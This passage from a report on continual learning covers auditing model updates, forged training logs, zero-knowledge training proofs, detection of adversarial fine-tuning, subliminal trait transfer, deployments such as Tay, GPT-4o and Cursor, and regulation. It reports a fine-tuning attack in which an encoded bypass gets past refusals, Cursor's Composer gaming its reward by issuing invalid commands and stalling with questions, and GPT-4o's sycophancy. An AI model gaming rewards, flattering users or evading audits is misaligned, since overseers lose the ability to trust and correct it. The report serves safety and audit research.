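where h is the list of activations in one layer, and v and b come from training on labelled examples. The operator raises an alarm if s passes a chosen limit. According to Chan, probes perform about as well as monitors that are themselves language models, at a fraction of the cost. A supplier could run one on every answer and wouldn't have to wait three days for a verdict. But v fits the activations of the version on which the supplier trained the probe. After several hundred updates, the same direction in the activations may mean something else, so the supplier would have to keep testing the probe as well.

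The Oxford initiative hopes for a more ambitious check on a model's internal features. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 features that produce a model's refusals, a program could check after every batch of updates whether those features were still intact. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and the initiative says nobody has mature tools for tracking them during training.

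Chan's other candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Her example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. If the laws change between 2025 and 2030, the correct behaviour changes too, but it should still be the same by day and by night. The tester doesn't need to know the new laws, so the test stays valid as the car learns them. The accountants could replace Mrs Hale's name on a tax return with someone else's and check that the tax due stays the same, whatever this year's rates are.

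A car that runs every red light, day and night, would also pass. Chan warns that researchers have not yet applied either technique to continual learning, and that the two are probably not sufficient. They aren't sufficient on their own even for today's frozen models.

### What weights and logs can prove about training data

An examiner may also need to know how a version of the model was produced. For example, when the supplier tells Mrs Hale that it has removed her data, she may reasonably ask for evidence.

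Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the finished weights can't provide it. Training usually averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. The earlier model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number. If it trains on batches of two, the weight moves halfway towards each batch's average. A batch of Mrs Hale's 8 and another client's 4 averages 6, so the weight moves to 3. A batch of 5 and 7 also moves it to 3, so nobody can tell from the 3 which batch the supplier used.

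A training log doesn't settle the question either. In a scheme called proof of learning, the trainer records each checkpoint w and the batch x that led to the next one. A verifier repeats each step and accepts it if

d(w_(t+1), g(w_t, x_t)) ≤ ε

where g is the training step, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε allows for small differences between computers. A dishonest supplier could look through its log for every batch that contained Mrs Hale's data, find substitute examples that produce nearly the same step, and hand over a log in which she never appears. The weights would be exactly what they were before. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that suitable substitutes exist under what they consider realistic assumptions about the data, and report finding them for standard models and datasets. The supplier has an advantage over an ordinary forger because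 it already has a genuine log and needs to change only some of the steps.

They conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure, and that an auditor must check whether the operator carried it out. We think this is right about proof, but the weights can still provide evidence against a supplier. If the model fails a relearning test, the supplier's claim is doubtful whatever its log contains, although passing wouldn't prove that the deletion succeeded.

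Forging also depends on choosing convenient examples after the fact. An auditor could make this harder by dictating the random order in which the data enter the batches. The supplier could also publish a hash of each batch as it trains, starting on the continual learner's first day, which would prevent it from rewriting the log without detection two years later. Neither measure would catch a supplier that disguised Mrs Hale's emails as somebody else's before training on them.

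Another approach changes what the auditor has to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on retraining "generally not auditable" because they compare the model with one that the auditor doesn't have. It proposes a statistical test of independence instead, and proves that if a model passes this test and stays useful, it also meets an approximate version of the usual standard.

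### Proofs of training and what they cost

The most direct way to check a training run is to repeat it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a system in which a trusted third party repeats the run while controlling for small hardware differences that would otherwise make the two runs diverge. In one comparison, the training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. If that ratio held for a language model, auditing every update would slightly more than double the total computing time. That might be acceptable for small updates, but the auditor would see the clients' emails, because repeating the training requires the same data.

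A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a trainer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The trainer then writes the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy them. A trainer who cheats has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

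Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs of several such systems and added their own, zkLLMPoT.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple classifier | About 1,000 | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| DPproof | Differentially private training of a simple classifier | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
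| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving an update of 500 steps would take about five days for its small image network. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with eight billion weights would need about 11 years. *zkDL* (2023), which the comparison leaves out, reports less than a second per step for a network with ten million weights. The same crude extrapolation gives less than five days for the eight-billion-weight model. The networks and the proof systems differ, so we wouldn't rely much on either figure. But a supplier that updates every six hours could use five-day proofs only if it ran many of them at once.

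Liang and colleagues avoid the training steps altogether and prove how well the finished model does on a test. The procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how strongly the model favours refusing harmful requests, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves what it scored.
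5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the range.

Because the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the texts, the trainer can't tune the model to those texts. The work required doesn't depend on how long the model has been learning, which suits a continual learner. The trainer must make a new commitment for each version, which takes about half an hour for a model with 13 billion weights. The proof then takes a little over two minutes. A supplier could fit both into a six-hour cycle.

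These timings are optimistic, though, because Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on made-up numbers and added up the results, instead of proving a complete run of a real model. The figures are also for a single text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a safety test had 1,000 texts and each proof took 50 seconds, the whole test would take about 14 hours. A model that scores well on the auditor's texts may still do badly on others, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a general guarantee of safety.

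Other systems, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, prove that a committed model produced a particular answer. After an accident, an investigator could use such a proof to establish which version had acted, without trusting the supplier's records.

### Certificates that allow some updates

A certificate might stay valid through many updates if the operator declared in advance which changes it might make. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) sets out an early version of this idea. An auditor puts questions to a platform's model, and the platform may then replace it with any model that gives the same answers to those questions. The audit is "manipulation-proof" if no such replacement can change the audited value by more than ε.

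It's hard to find a useful number of questions. A large neural network could keep all 1,000 of its audited answers and change almost everything else. If the auditor asks enough questions to rule that out, the model can barely change, according to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026). The operator then gets a lasting certificate, but the system has practically stopped learning.

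In their alternative, the owner tells the auditor which class of models, F, it may switch to. The auditor then looks for models in F that have the same value of the audited property as the present one. They concentrate on statistical parity, a measure of how differently a model treats two groups:

μ(f) = |P(f(x) = 1 | group A) − P(f(x) = 1 | group B)|

For example, a lender that approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women has a value of 0.10.

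If F contains a finite number of models, |F|, the number of labelled examples that the auditor needs to find one suitable replacement is at most about

(18/ε²) × ln(8|F|/δ)

where ε is the permitted error and δ the chance of exceeding it. With both at 0.05, a choice of 1,000 models requires about 86,000 examples, and a choice of a million requires about 136,000. A thousand times as much freedom therefore costs the auditor less than 60 per cent more work. Identifying every suitable replacement, so that the owner could choose freely among them, is harder.

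For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu define a measure of complexity called the SP dimension. They argue that the auditor can find a suitable replacement if and only if this dimension is finite, and that classes of unlimited complexity can't be audited. Any real network has limited complexity, but auditing one with billions of weights might take far more examples than anyone could collect.

One of the supporting lemmas also seems to contain a mistake. It concerns the largest sets of points that the models in F can label in every possible way, and its proof includes the claim that such a set must contain members of both groups. This can't be true in general, because for some classes the largest set has only one point. The result for finite classes has a standard form and doesn't appear to depend on the lemma, but somebody should check the SP dimension before an auditor relies on it.

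Their experiments were small. They replaced a simple classifier with a small neural network or a random forest, using criminal justice records in one case and school records in the other. With 1,000 examples, the estimates of statistical parity were off by about 0.023 and 0.008. They suggest language models as a future application. But statistical parity averages over many yes-or-no decisions, so a single answer that helps someone build a weapon would hardly affect it.

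### Finding out what an update changed

If a full test after every update is too slow, an operator could look for what the update changed and test only that. No such method can catch everything, because some hidden behaviours are provably undetectable by any practical inspection.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to audit fine-tuning. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model as it was before and after training, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the update a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight kinds of malicious training and five harmless ones, all applied to OpenAI models, and ran 20 audits of each.

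In one attack, the training data taught the model a secret code. The trained model fulfilled harmful requests in code but still refused them in plain English, so an ordinary safety benchmark would have missed the change. The agent worked out the code from three training examples and used it to ask the old and new models how to make a bomb. The old model didn't understand the question, and the new one answered it.

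The table shows the percentage of malicious updates that the agent detected at three rates of false alarms.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Questions, data and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
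| The same, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The best result, 56.2 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, is less certain than it looks because the team ran only 100 audits of harmless updates, covering just five models. With 100 audits, a 1 per cent rate means a single false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, the extra tools made the agent much worse. Some false alarms may have been partly justified, though, since harmless training can also weaken refusals.

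A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would give a supplier with one model and four updates a day about 15 false alarms a year. A supplier with a million personal models updated as often would get 40,000 a day. If harmful updates were rare, say 100 in every 100,000, the agent would catch about 56 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false. The supplier could still use the agent to decide which models to test properly.

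Researchers can also compare the two models' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that needs no access to the training data. The team ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after training on a narrow subject, and calculated the average change in the activations of the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

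δ_j = average of (h_j, after − h_j, before)

They then translated δ_j into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments", even though the web texts had nothing to do with finance. They also added δ_j to the activations while the model was writing, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. An agent given these clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The study covered 33 trained models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

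These traces mostly disappeared when the team mixed ordinary pre-training text into the training data. They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs when every example shares the same theme. A month of conversations with an accountant's clients would probably be more varied, so the method might find less in it. Replaying old examples, which helps a model keep its refusals, adds more variety and could make the other effects of an update harder to see.

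In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that lets a model describe in plain language how an update has changed it. They trained the adapter on artificial weight changes with known descriptions, then attached it to another updated version of the same model. They demonstrated the method on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts, and call both demonstrations proofs of concept. An examiner can test whether a described change is real, but can't easily find a change that the description leaves out.

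With all of these methods, the operator should compare each new version with the last version that passed a full test, because comparing it with the previous version could miss the gradual drift described earlier.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The Oxford initiative proposes that developers keep detailed logs of what a model learns after release. Auditing these logs might partly replace testing the model if an examiner could recognise harmful lessons by reading them. Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows why it isn't safe to assume an examiner could.

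*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names the cat much more often than before. The teacher's preference apparently slightly affects which digits it chooses, and the student picks up the preference by learning to imitate those choices.

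Egler and colleagues included a student model trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher among their eight attacks. Their agent had great difficulty detecting this attack from the data alone, and a person wouldn't see anything wrong with a sequence such as "412, 533, 654" either.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments on a Qwen model with seven billion weights, it was weak when they trained a LoRA adapter of low or high rank, strongest at ranks in between, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Before training, the model named the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time. After they trained a rank-32 adapter on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per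 cent of the time with no system prompt.

This is reassuring for a supplier that trains all of its model's weights, but less so for one that gives each client a separate LoRA adapter, which is otherwise among the safest arrangements. We also can't be sure that adapters explain every case. The original study found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

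An examiner therefore has to test the updated model as well as read its data, and the test should use the system prompt from training. In the wolf experiment, a test without that prompt would have missed most of the change. The log should also record who or what wrote each piece of training text, because the text most likely to carry hidden traits comes from another version of the same model. A continual learner that trains on its own answers, or on those of other clients' assistants, would produce a lot of such text.

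Comparing a model's activations before and after training may help show what it learned when the training data don't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* included one student model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The words that best matched the change in its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". But this student had trained only on numbers, and a few thousand numbers scattered through a month of ordinary conversations might leave a much fainter trace.

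## Systems that already learn in use, and the rules that govern them

Several companies already train models on what their users do and release the updated models to the public. Most do this in batches. They collect data for a while, train a new version and replace the old one, usually after some tests. Each user therefore deals with a fixed model, even if the company replaces it a few hours later. A system could also learn immediately, so that one person's message changes the answer the next person gets, but then nobody could stop a bad lesson before it reached users.

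### Tay

The best-known system that seemed to learn immediately is Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist abuse. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and then produced offensive posts of its own.

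Microsoft wrote in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that before launching Tay it had built filters and studied how varied groups of users talked to the chatbot, but had overlooked this kind of attack.

Tay is weaker evidence about continual learning than its fame suggests. Neowin reported that users could tell it to repeat what they had said, which a program can do without learning. Microsoft's apology doesn't explain how Tay learned, so we can't tell whether its weights changed from one conversation to the next.

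### Keyboards trained on millions of phones

Google trains the small language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe the procedure:

1. A phone that is charging and on an unmetered network downloads the current model and trains it on text typed on that phone.
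2. If the resulting change to the weights is larger than a set limit, the phone shrinks it.
3. Google combines the changes from at least 6,500 phones, adds random noise and updates the shared model.
4. After hundreds or thousands of these rounds, Google tries the model on some of its users before releasing it.

A phone that has taken part must usually wait two to six days before it can do so again. This wait, together with the limit and the noise, provides the differential privacy described earlier. Americans picked the keyboard's suggestions only 0.39 per cent less often than with a model trained without privacy. Germans picked them 8.28 per cent more often than with their old keyboard, which used a simpler model based on word counts. Some training runs failed, including one for German that made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds, but failures at that stage don't reach users. *Synthetic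 and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Google was using differential privacy to train every Gboard language model that learned from user data.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which phones upload encrypted text and a server does the training. Only a sealed environment inside the server's processor can decrypt the text, and only to run programs that Google has listed in a public log. Each phone checks the log before uploading. Google trained an English model this way in three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one.

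Gboard mostly avoids the problem of unlearning. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes the aim as a model that would not be statistically distinct if Google removed everything one user had contributed. How close Google comes to this aim depends on a number, ρ, which measures how much influence one phone can have. It was 0.641 for the old English model and 0.215 for the new one. We can convert it to the ε used earlier with a standard formula:

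ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ at one in ten billion, ε is about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. One phone's data could therefore make a given outcome up to about 4,100 times as likely under the old guarantee and 106 times under the new one, apart from the allowance δ. These are worst cases, and the real influence of one phone among millions is probably far smaller. But neither model's guarantee is equivalent to deletion.

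The new system also makes some progress on auditing. Thudi and colleagues showed that a supplier could forge its training log after the fact. Google would find this harder, because the hardware decrypts the phones' data only for published programs that outsiders can read. This lets outsiders check how Google trained the model, but not how good the model is. Google can also still keep some of the processing of each user's data secret, and the system relies on processors with known security weaknesses.

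We can learn little from Gboard about preserving alignment. The models trained on the new system have at most ten million weights and mainly predict words. They might suggest an offensive word, but they have no policy on helping with crimes for later training to weaken. Google is also careful about what larger models learn from users. According to Xu and Zhang, it trains Gboard's proofreading model on artificial text and uses small private models to identify the examples that most resemble real typing.

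The new system is further from continuous learning than the old one. Google collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days and then started training, so later uploads could not affect that model. The old system trained for 38 days as phones became available but reached only 8.5 million phones. Collecting uploads before training let Google include more people and space out each phone's contributions, which improves the privacy guarantee.

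### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At that time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

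OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tested models for ability and safety, had experts talk to them, and then tried them on a small number of users. The update scored well on the tests, and the users liked it. Some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release it.

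Among other changes, the update used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. The trial with users also relied partly on these ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. This case is close to the Oxford initiative's example of the coding assistant, although OpenAI trained its model in one batch and the assistant learned continuously.

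Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for how models should behave already had an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI hadn't turned that section into a test that could block a release. It has since promised to do so.

OpenAI repaired the model quickly because it had released the changes in a single batch. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This also removed anything useful the model had learned from the update, but only that one update was lost. If OpenAI had been releasing a new version every five hours, about ten more would have followed in the two days between the end of the rollout and the decision to act.

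### Coding models that change within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions at about that speed. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

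0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, which gives Cursor a reason to release each version quickly. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect the data for the next step. The model that came out of this process made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Jain doesn't mention any test between steps. That may be tolerable for a model whose bad suggestions a programmer can ignore, but it would be reckless for one that acts on its own.

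Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, can run commands and edit files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle the company turns billions of tokens of user activity into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version, releasing it if the tests show no significant decline. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

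Cursor versions and regression-tests its continuously updating model several times a day, which contradicts Aubakirova and Bornstein's statement that neither is possible for such a model. But Cursor's account doesn't indicate that the tests cover harmful requests, and a five-hour cycle is too short for safety tests that take days.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor used to throw away any training example in which the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it escape the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of replies with edits had fallen, and changed the reward. It apparently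 had not found the problem in its tests before release.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain. That seems right when users can see the fault. The argument has limits, though, because the users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it.

### How far the evidence from these systems goes

The table gives our judgement of how each operator dealt with the three problems.

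| System | Time between versions | Unlearning | Alignment preservation | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Unclear | Avoided by shutting it down | Failed within a day | Unclear |
| Gboard | Weeks or months | Mostly avoided with differential privacy | Hardly arises | Partly managed; outsiders can read the training program |
| GPT-4o | About ten weeks | Avoided by restoring the old version | Failed, then repaired the same way | Managed inside the company |
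| Cursor Tab | About two hours | Not described | Hardly arises | Fixed versions, but no tests described |
| Composer | Five hours or more | Not described | Partly managed; Cursor caught two kinds of cheating | Managed inside the company |

No operator in the table removed a specific person's influence from the finished weights. If Mrs Hale had typed her secrets into any of these products, the operator's only options would have been to limit her influence in advance or go back to an older version.

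All of these systems except Tay clearly learn in batches, so they are evidence about fast retraining and hardly any evidence about models that change during a conversation. They also get unusually quick feedback. A programmer accepts or deletes a suggestion within seconds, and Composer's users respond within an hour. If the accountants' assistant makes a mistake in a tax return, the feedback may be a letter from the tax office a year later. By then, a model that updated every five hours could have been updated about 1,750 times. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

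These deployments show that companies can now manage some continual learning, but their success doesn't carry over to general agents whose weights change without limit.

Newer products go a little further. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up, lets other companies connect an openly available model to their software and retrain it automatically on feedback. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. The founders stress that people stay in control of the training, but the report doesn't describe the tests that a new version must pass. The software company MVTec has added a continual learning feature for cameras that inspect products in factories, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder models, released in October 2026, keep information from one conversation to the next. The Tribune's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models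 to advance ‘personal superintelligence’ push* doesn't make clear whether this changes any weights.

Models that edit their own weights are still at the research stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received a copy of its own weights and looked for improvements without training tools. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session began from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show what a long series of edits would do. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

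### Approving changes in advance

American and European lawmakers have both provided for products that change, so the Oxford initiative is only partly right to say that current rules assume a clear line between developing a product and using it.

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. In December 2022 Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, and if the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes in it without asking again. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess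 their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version, as long as that version still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a reserved set of scans. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it must submit a new application.

The plan is an update gate with a regulator's approval. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically, so the law doesn't forbid a device that updates itself. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency described the devices it had authorised so far as typically "locked", meaning that they gave the same result each time for the same input. Its public list of AI devices doesn't record how each one updates, so we can't tell from it whether any device authorised since then learns without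 a release step. A maker would find it hard to get permission for such a device, because it would have to specify in advance how it would test changes that depended on future patients.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the law. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become its future inputs. These duties don't apply yet, and they wouldn't cover most keyboards or coding assistants.

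Both laws work best when the company can say what the system will learn. The maker of the stroke software can do this, but the supplier of a general assistant could hardly list everything the assistant might learn from its users. A plan consisting only of "the model will learn from conversations" would set no limit. Ajarra and Basu's method of certifying future models has the same limitation.

The Oxford initiative suggests some ways to fill the gap. Regulators could require a new evaluation whenever a model has moved a certain distance from the version evaluators tested, and each evaluation could state how long it remains valid. Developers might also have to keep the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. The initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The distance rule is the easiest to apply, but a small change to the weights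 can cause a large change in behaviour, so regulators would need evidence about what distance is safe.

### Deleting data and destroying models

Continual learning makes it harder for companies to honour people's right to have their personal data erased. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and of the British version, gives people this right in many cases, and a company normally has a month to respond to a request. The right doesn't override other legal duties, so Mrs Hale's accountants may have to keep some of her tax records, but that exception is unlikely to cover a note saying that her husband reads her email.

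The regulation doesn't specify whether a model's weights contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting such data out of it is insignificant. Under the opinion, regulators must judge this case by case. If a developer broke the law in training a model, regulators can order it to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model itself.

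American regulators have already required companies to delete models built with user data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The commission's 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

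These orders avoid the unlearning problem by removing everything the model learned. A company that has to destroy a frozen model loses one product and can train another, but with a continual learner the loss grows the longer the model has been learning. If the assistant's supplier used somebody's data unlawfully in the first month, every later version would descend from the model trained on that data, and if ordered to destroy them all, the supplier would lose everything the model had learned since. The supplier would therefore have a good reason to keep clients' data in notes or separate adapters.

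### Liability for what a model learns

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued in Mint in October 2026 that the law should rely less on evaluation before release, because it shows only what a model could do on the day of the test. Regulators also use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a small model that keeps learning could become dangerous while staying well below their thresholds. He imagines a law firm whose model becomes very good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit, and a hospital whose model learns how to kill patients without detection.

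Matthan would make the organisation that uses the model strictly liable for any harm that results, whatever precautions it took. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning, and their liability would end once they had. He compares developers to electricity companies, which are responsible for the supply up to the meter but not for a household's wiring.

Strict liability has an advantage because regulators don't have to predict what a model will learn, and a firm that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test updates, keep old versions and limit what the model learns. The firm also knows more about its own data than the developer does.

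The comparison with electricity is less convincing. Training on a firm's data can weaken the developer's safeguards, whereas a household's wiring doesn't alter the current it receives. Matthan accepts this and makes durable safeguards a condition of the developer's protection, but nobody yet knows how to build them reliably. Even the best method that Bach and colleagues tested left the models less safe than before. If courts enforced the condition, few developers would qualify, and if they didn't, firms would pay for faults in a product they couldn't inspect.

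It can also be hard to tell where the developer's role ends and the operator's begins. Google, OpenAI and Cursor train and run their own learning models, so the developer and the operator are the same company. If the accountants' supplier trains one model on the conversations of all its clients, the accountants control very little of what it learns. Matthan's rule fits Trajectory's customers better, because each of them chooses the data for its own model.

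European law puts more of the burden on developers. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers, including software developers, liable for defective products without proof of fault. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to decide how these rules apply to a model that has learned from both its developer and its user.

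Liability also works only if the person harmed can find out what happened and the defendant can pay. Mrs Hale would notice if the assistant emailed her bad news, but someone whose chatbot encouraged a rash decision might never link the decision to the chatbot. A small firm could go bankrupt before compensating the victims of a serious accident, unless the law required it to carry insurance. And a court dividing the blame between a developer and a firm would need the saved versions and training logs from before the accident, which they might not have kept unless a regulator required it.

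## What researchers and developers expect

Lawmakers and judges have to decide how to treat continual learners before anyone has much experience with them, so they are likely to ask experts whether the safety problems can be solved. Nobody appears to have published a survey of researchers on this question, whether for unlearning, alignment preservation or auditability. The only evidence of what researchers expect comes from essays, talks and interviews by people who chose to speak about the subject and may not be typical of the field.

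Expert forecasts are most reliable when the experts have made many similar forecasts and soon found out which were wrong. Weather forecasters get this practice every day. As far as we know, nobody has run a general assistant that changed its own weights freely for years, so experts haven't had this practice with continual learning. They may still know useful things that outsiders don't, such as which methods failed in unpublished tests, but we can learn more from their reasons than from how confident they sound.

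### Core beliefs that change slowly

Chan gives the most direct argument for optimism. She thinks the problem of keeping a model aligned is closely related to catastrophic forgetting and to coping with data that differ from the training data, both of which continual learning researchers already study. She suggests that if they solve continual learning "in the right ways", they can avoid the safety problems too, though she put this to her audience as a question.

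Chan's idea of the right way borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge. Those near the centre, such as the rules of logic and (in Chan's version) fundamental values, have much more support and are harder to give up. Suppose an accountant who trusts Mrs Hale finds an unexplained £5,000 in her records. The accountant will probably look for a gift or a typing error before deciding that she is a criminal, and won't conclude that fraud is acceptable. Chan also cites evidence that the brain's cortex learns quickly only when new information fits existing knowledge, and otherwise learns gradually. A model that worked like this could pick up a client's habits in a day and still need overwhelming evidence to change its position on helping with fraud.

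Neural networks may already have something like a core. Chan mentions a finding that fine-tuning tends to add a shallow "wrapper" around circuits the model already has. This could be bad for safety, because models learn to refuse mostly in post-training, so their refusals may belong to the wrapper, while the core consists of whatever they learned from raw text. Chan asks how developers could make sure that the inner beliefs are the right ones, and whether they could use replay or elastic weight consolidation to build a core that doesn't change. In the experiments described earlier, replay protected refusals well through one new task, but elastic weight consolidation was unreliable.

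A fixed core might not be enough, because values depend on ordinary concepts, which keep changing. Samuel Knoche calls this problem ontology shift in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026). If a model's concept of "harm" or "deception" changes, a rule that uses that concept will have different effects even though the rule's wording stays the same. For example, the accountants' assistant may have a firm rule against discussing a client's affairs with outsiders. After working with many couples who manage their money together, it might start to treat a husband and wife as one client. It could then tell Mr Hale everything without breaking the rule as it now interprets it.

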